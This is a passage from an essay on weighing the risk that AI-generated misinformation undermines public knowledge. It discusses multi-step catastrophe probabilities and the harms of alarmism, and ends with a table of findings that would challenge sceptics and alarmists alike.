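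Each uncertain step that a catastrophe requires makes it less likely. If five things must go wrong, and each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is about 3%. If each has a 90% chance, it is about 59%. A convincing story can make people think the risk is close to 59% when the evidence supports a figure below 3%. But there may be several routes to disaster, and the total risk depends on all of them.

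It would be unreasonable to ignore the danger until someone can describe the entire path to catastrophe. In 1957, few people could have predicted how inflexible grain quotas, exaggerated harvest reports and the silencing of critics would combine to starve millions of people in China. But an imagined disaster isn't likely just because real ones are hard to predict. It is fair to ask for evidence about each step separately, including the step from a false belief to a deadly decision.

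Exaggerating the risk can also do harm. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts feared voters would start doubting real material as well as falling for fakes. The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote suggests in Marketplace's *Should we worry about deepfakes and an epistemic apocalypse?* (2023) that warnings may cause more of this doubt than deepfakes do. He argues that reading a book about an epistemic apocalypse might make people distrust all videos, whereas seeing one fake video doesn't. Simon and colleagues also warn that excessive alarm could reduce trust in accurate news. These are reasons to describe the risk precisely, but they don't show that it is small.

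The word "catastrophe" is easiest to defend when someone names the other danger, such as a pandemic in which people reject a working vaccine.

### What would embarrass each side

Both sides should be able to name results that they would find hard to explain.

| Question | Awkward result for sceptics | Awkward result for people who fear a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Does demand limit misinformation? | In a long trial, ordinary chatbot use gives people false beliefs they had shown no interest in | After years of heavy use, people are as accurate as similar people who rarely use chatbots |
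| Do election fakes matter? | Careful studies find that AI-generated material changed the results of several national elections | AI advertising keeps growing, but has no more effect than other advertising |
| Are older weaknesses to blame? | Error correction gets worse in countries with trusted, well-funded institutions after they adopt AI | It gets worse only where it was already declining, however much AI people use |
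| Can societies adapt? | Institutions take longer each year to correct AI-related errors | Corrections become faster even as AI output grows |
| Does AI help on balance? | Experts with AI miss dangerous errors that they used to catch | Experts with AI catch more errors, and keep their skills when it is switched off |

Researchers could get some of these results within a few years. They can compare AI-generated advertisements with ordinary ones during the 2026 midterms, and hospitals can already test how doctors perform when the AI is off. A few years without obvious trouble would be less informative, because a society that depended on an excellent AI would also see no obvious trouble until the AI made a serious mistake.
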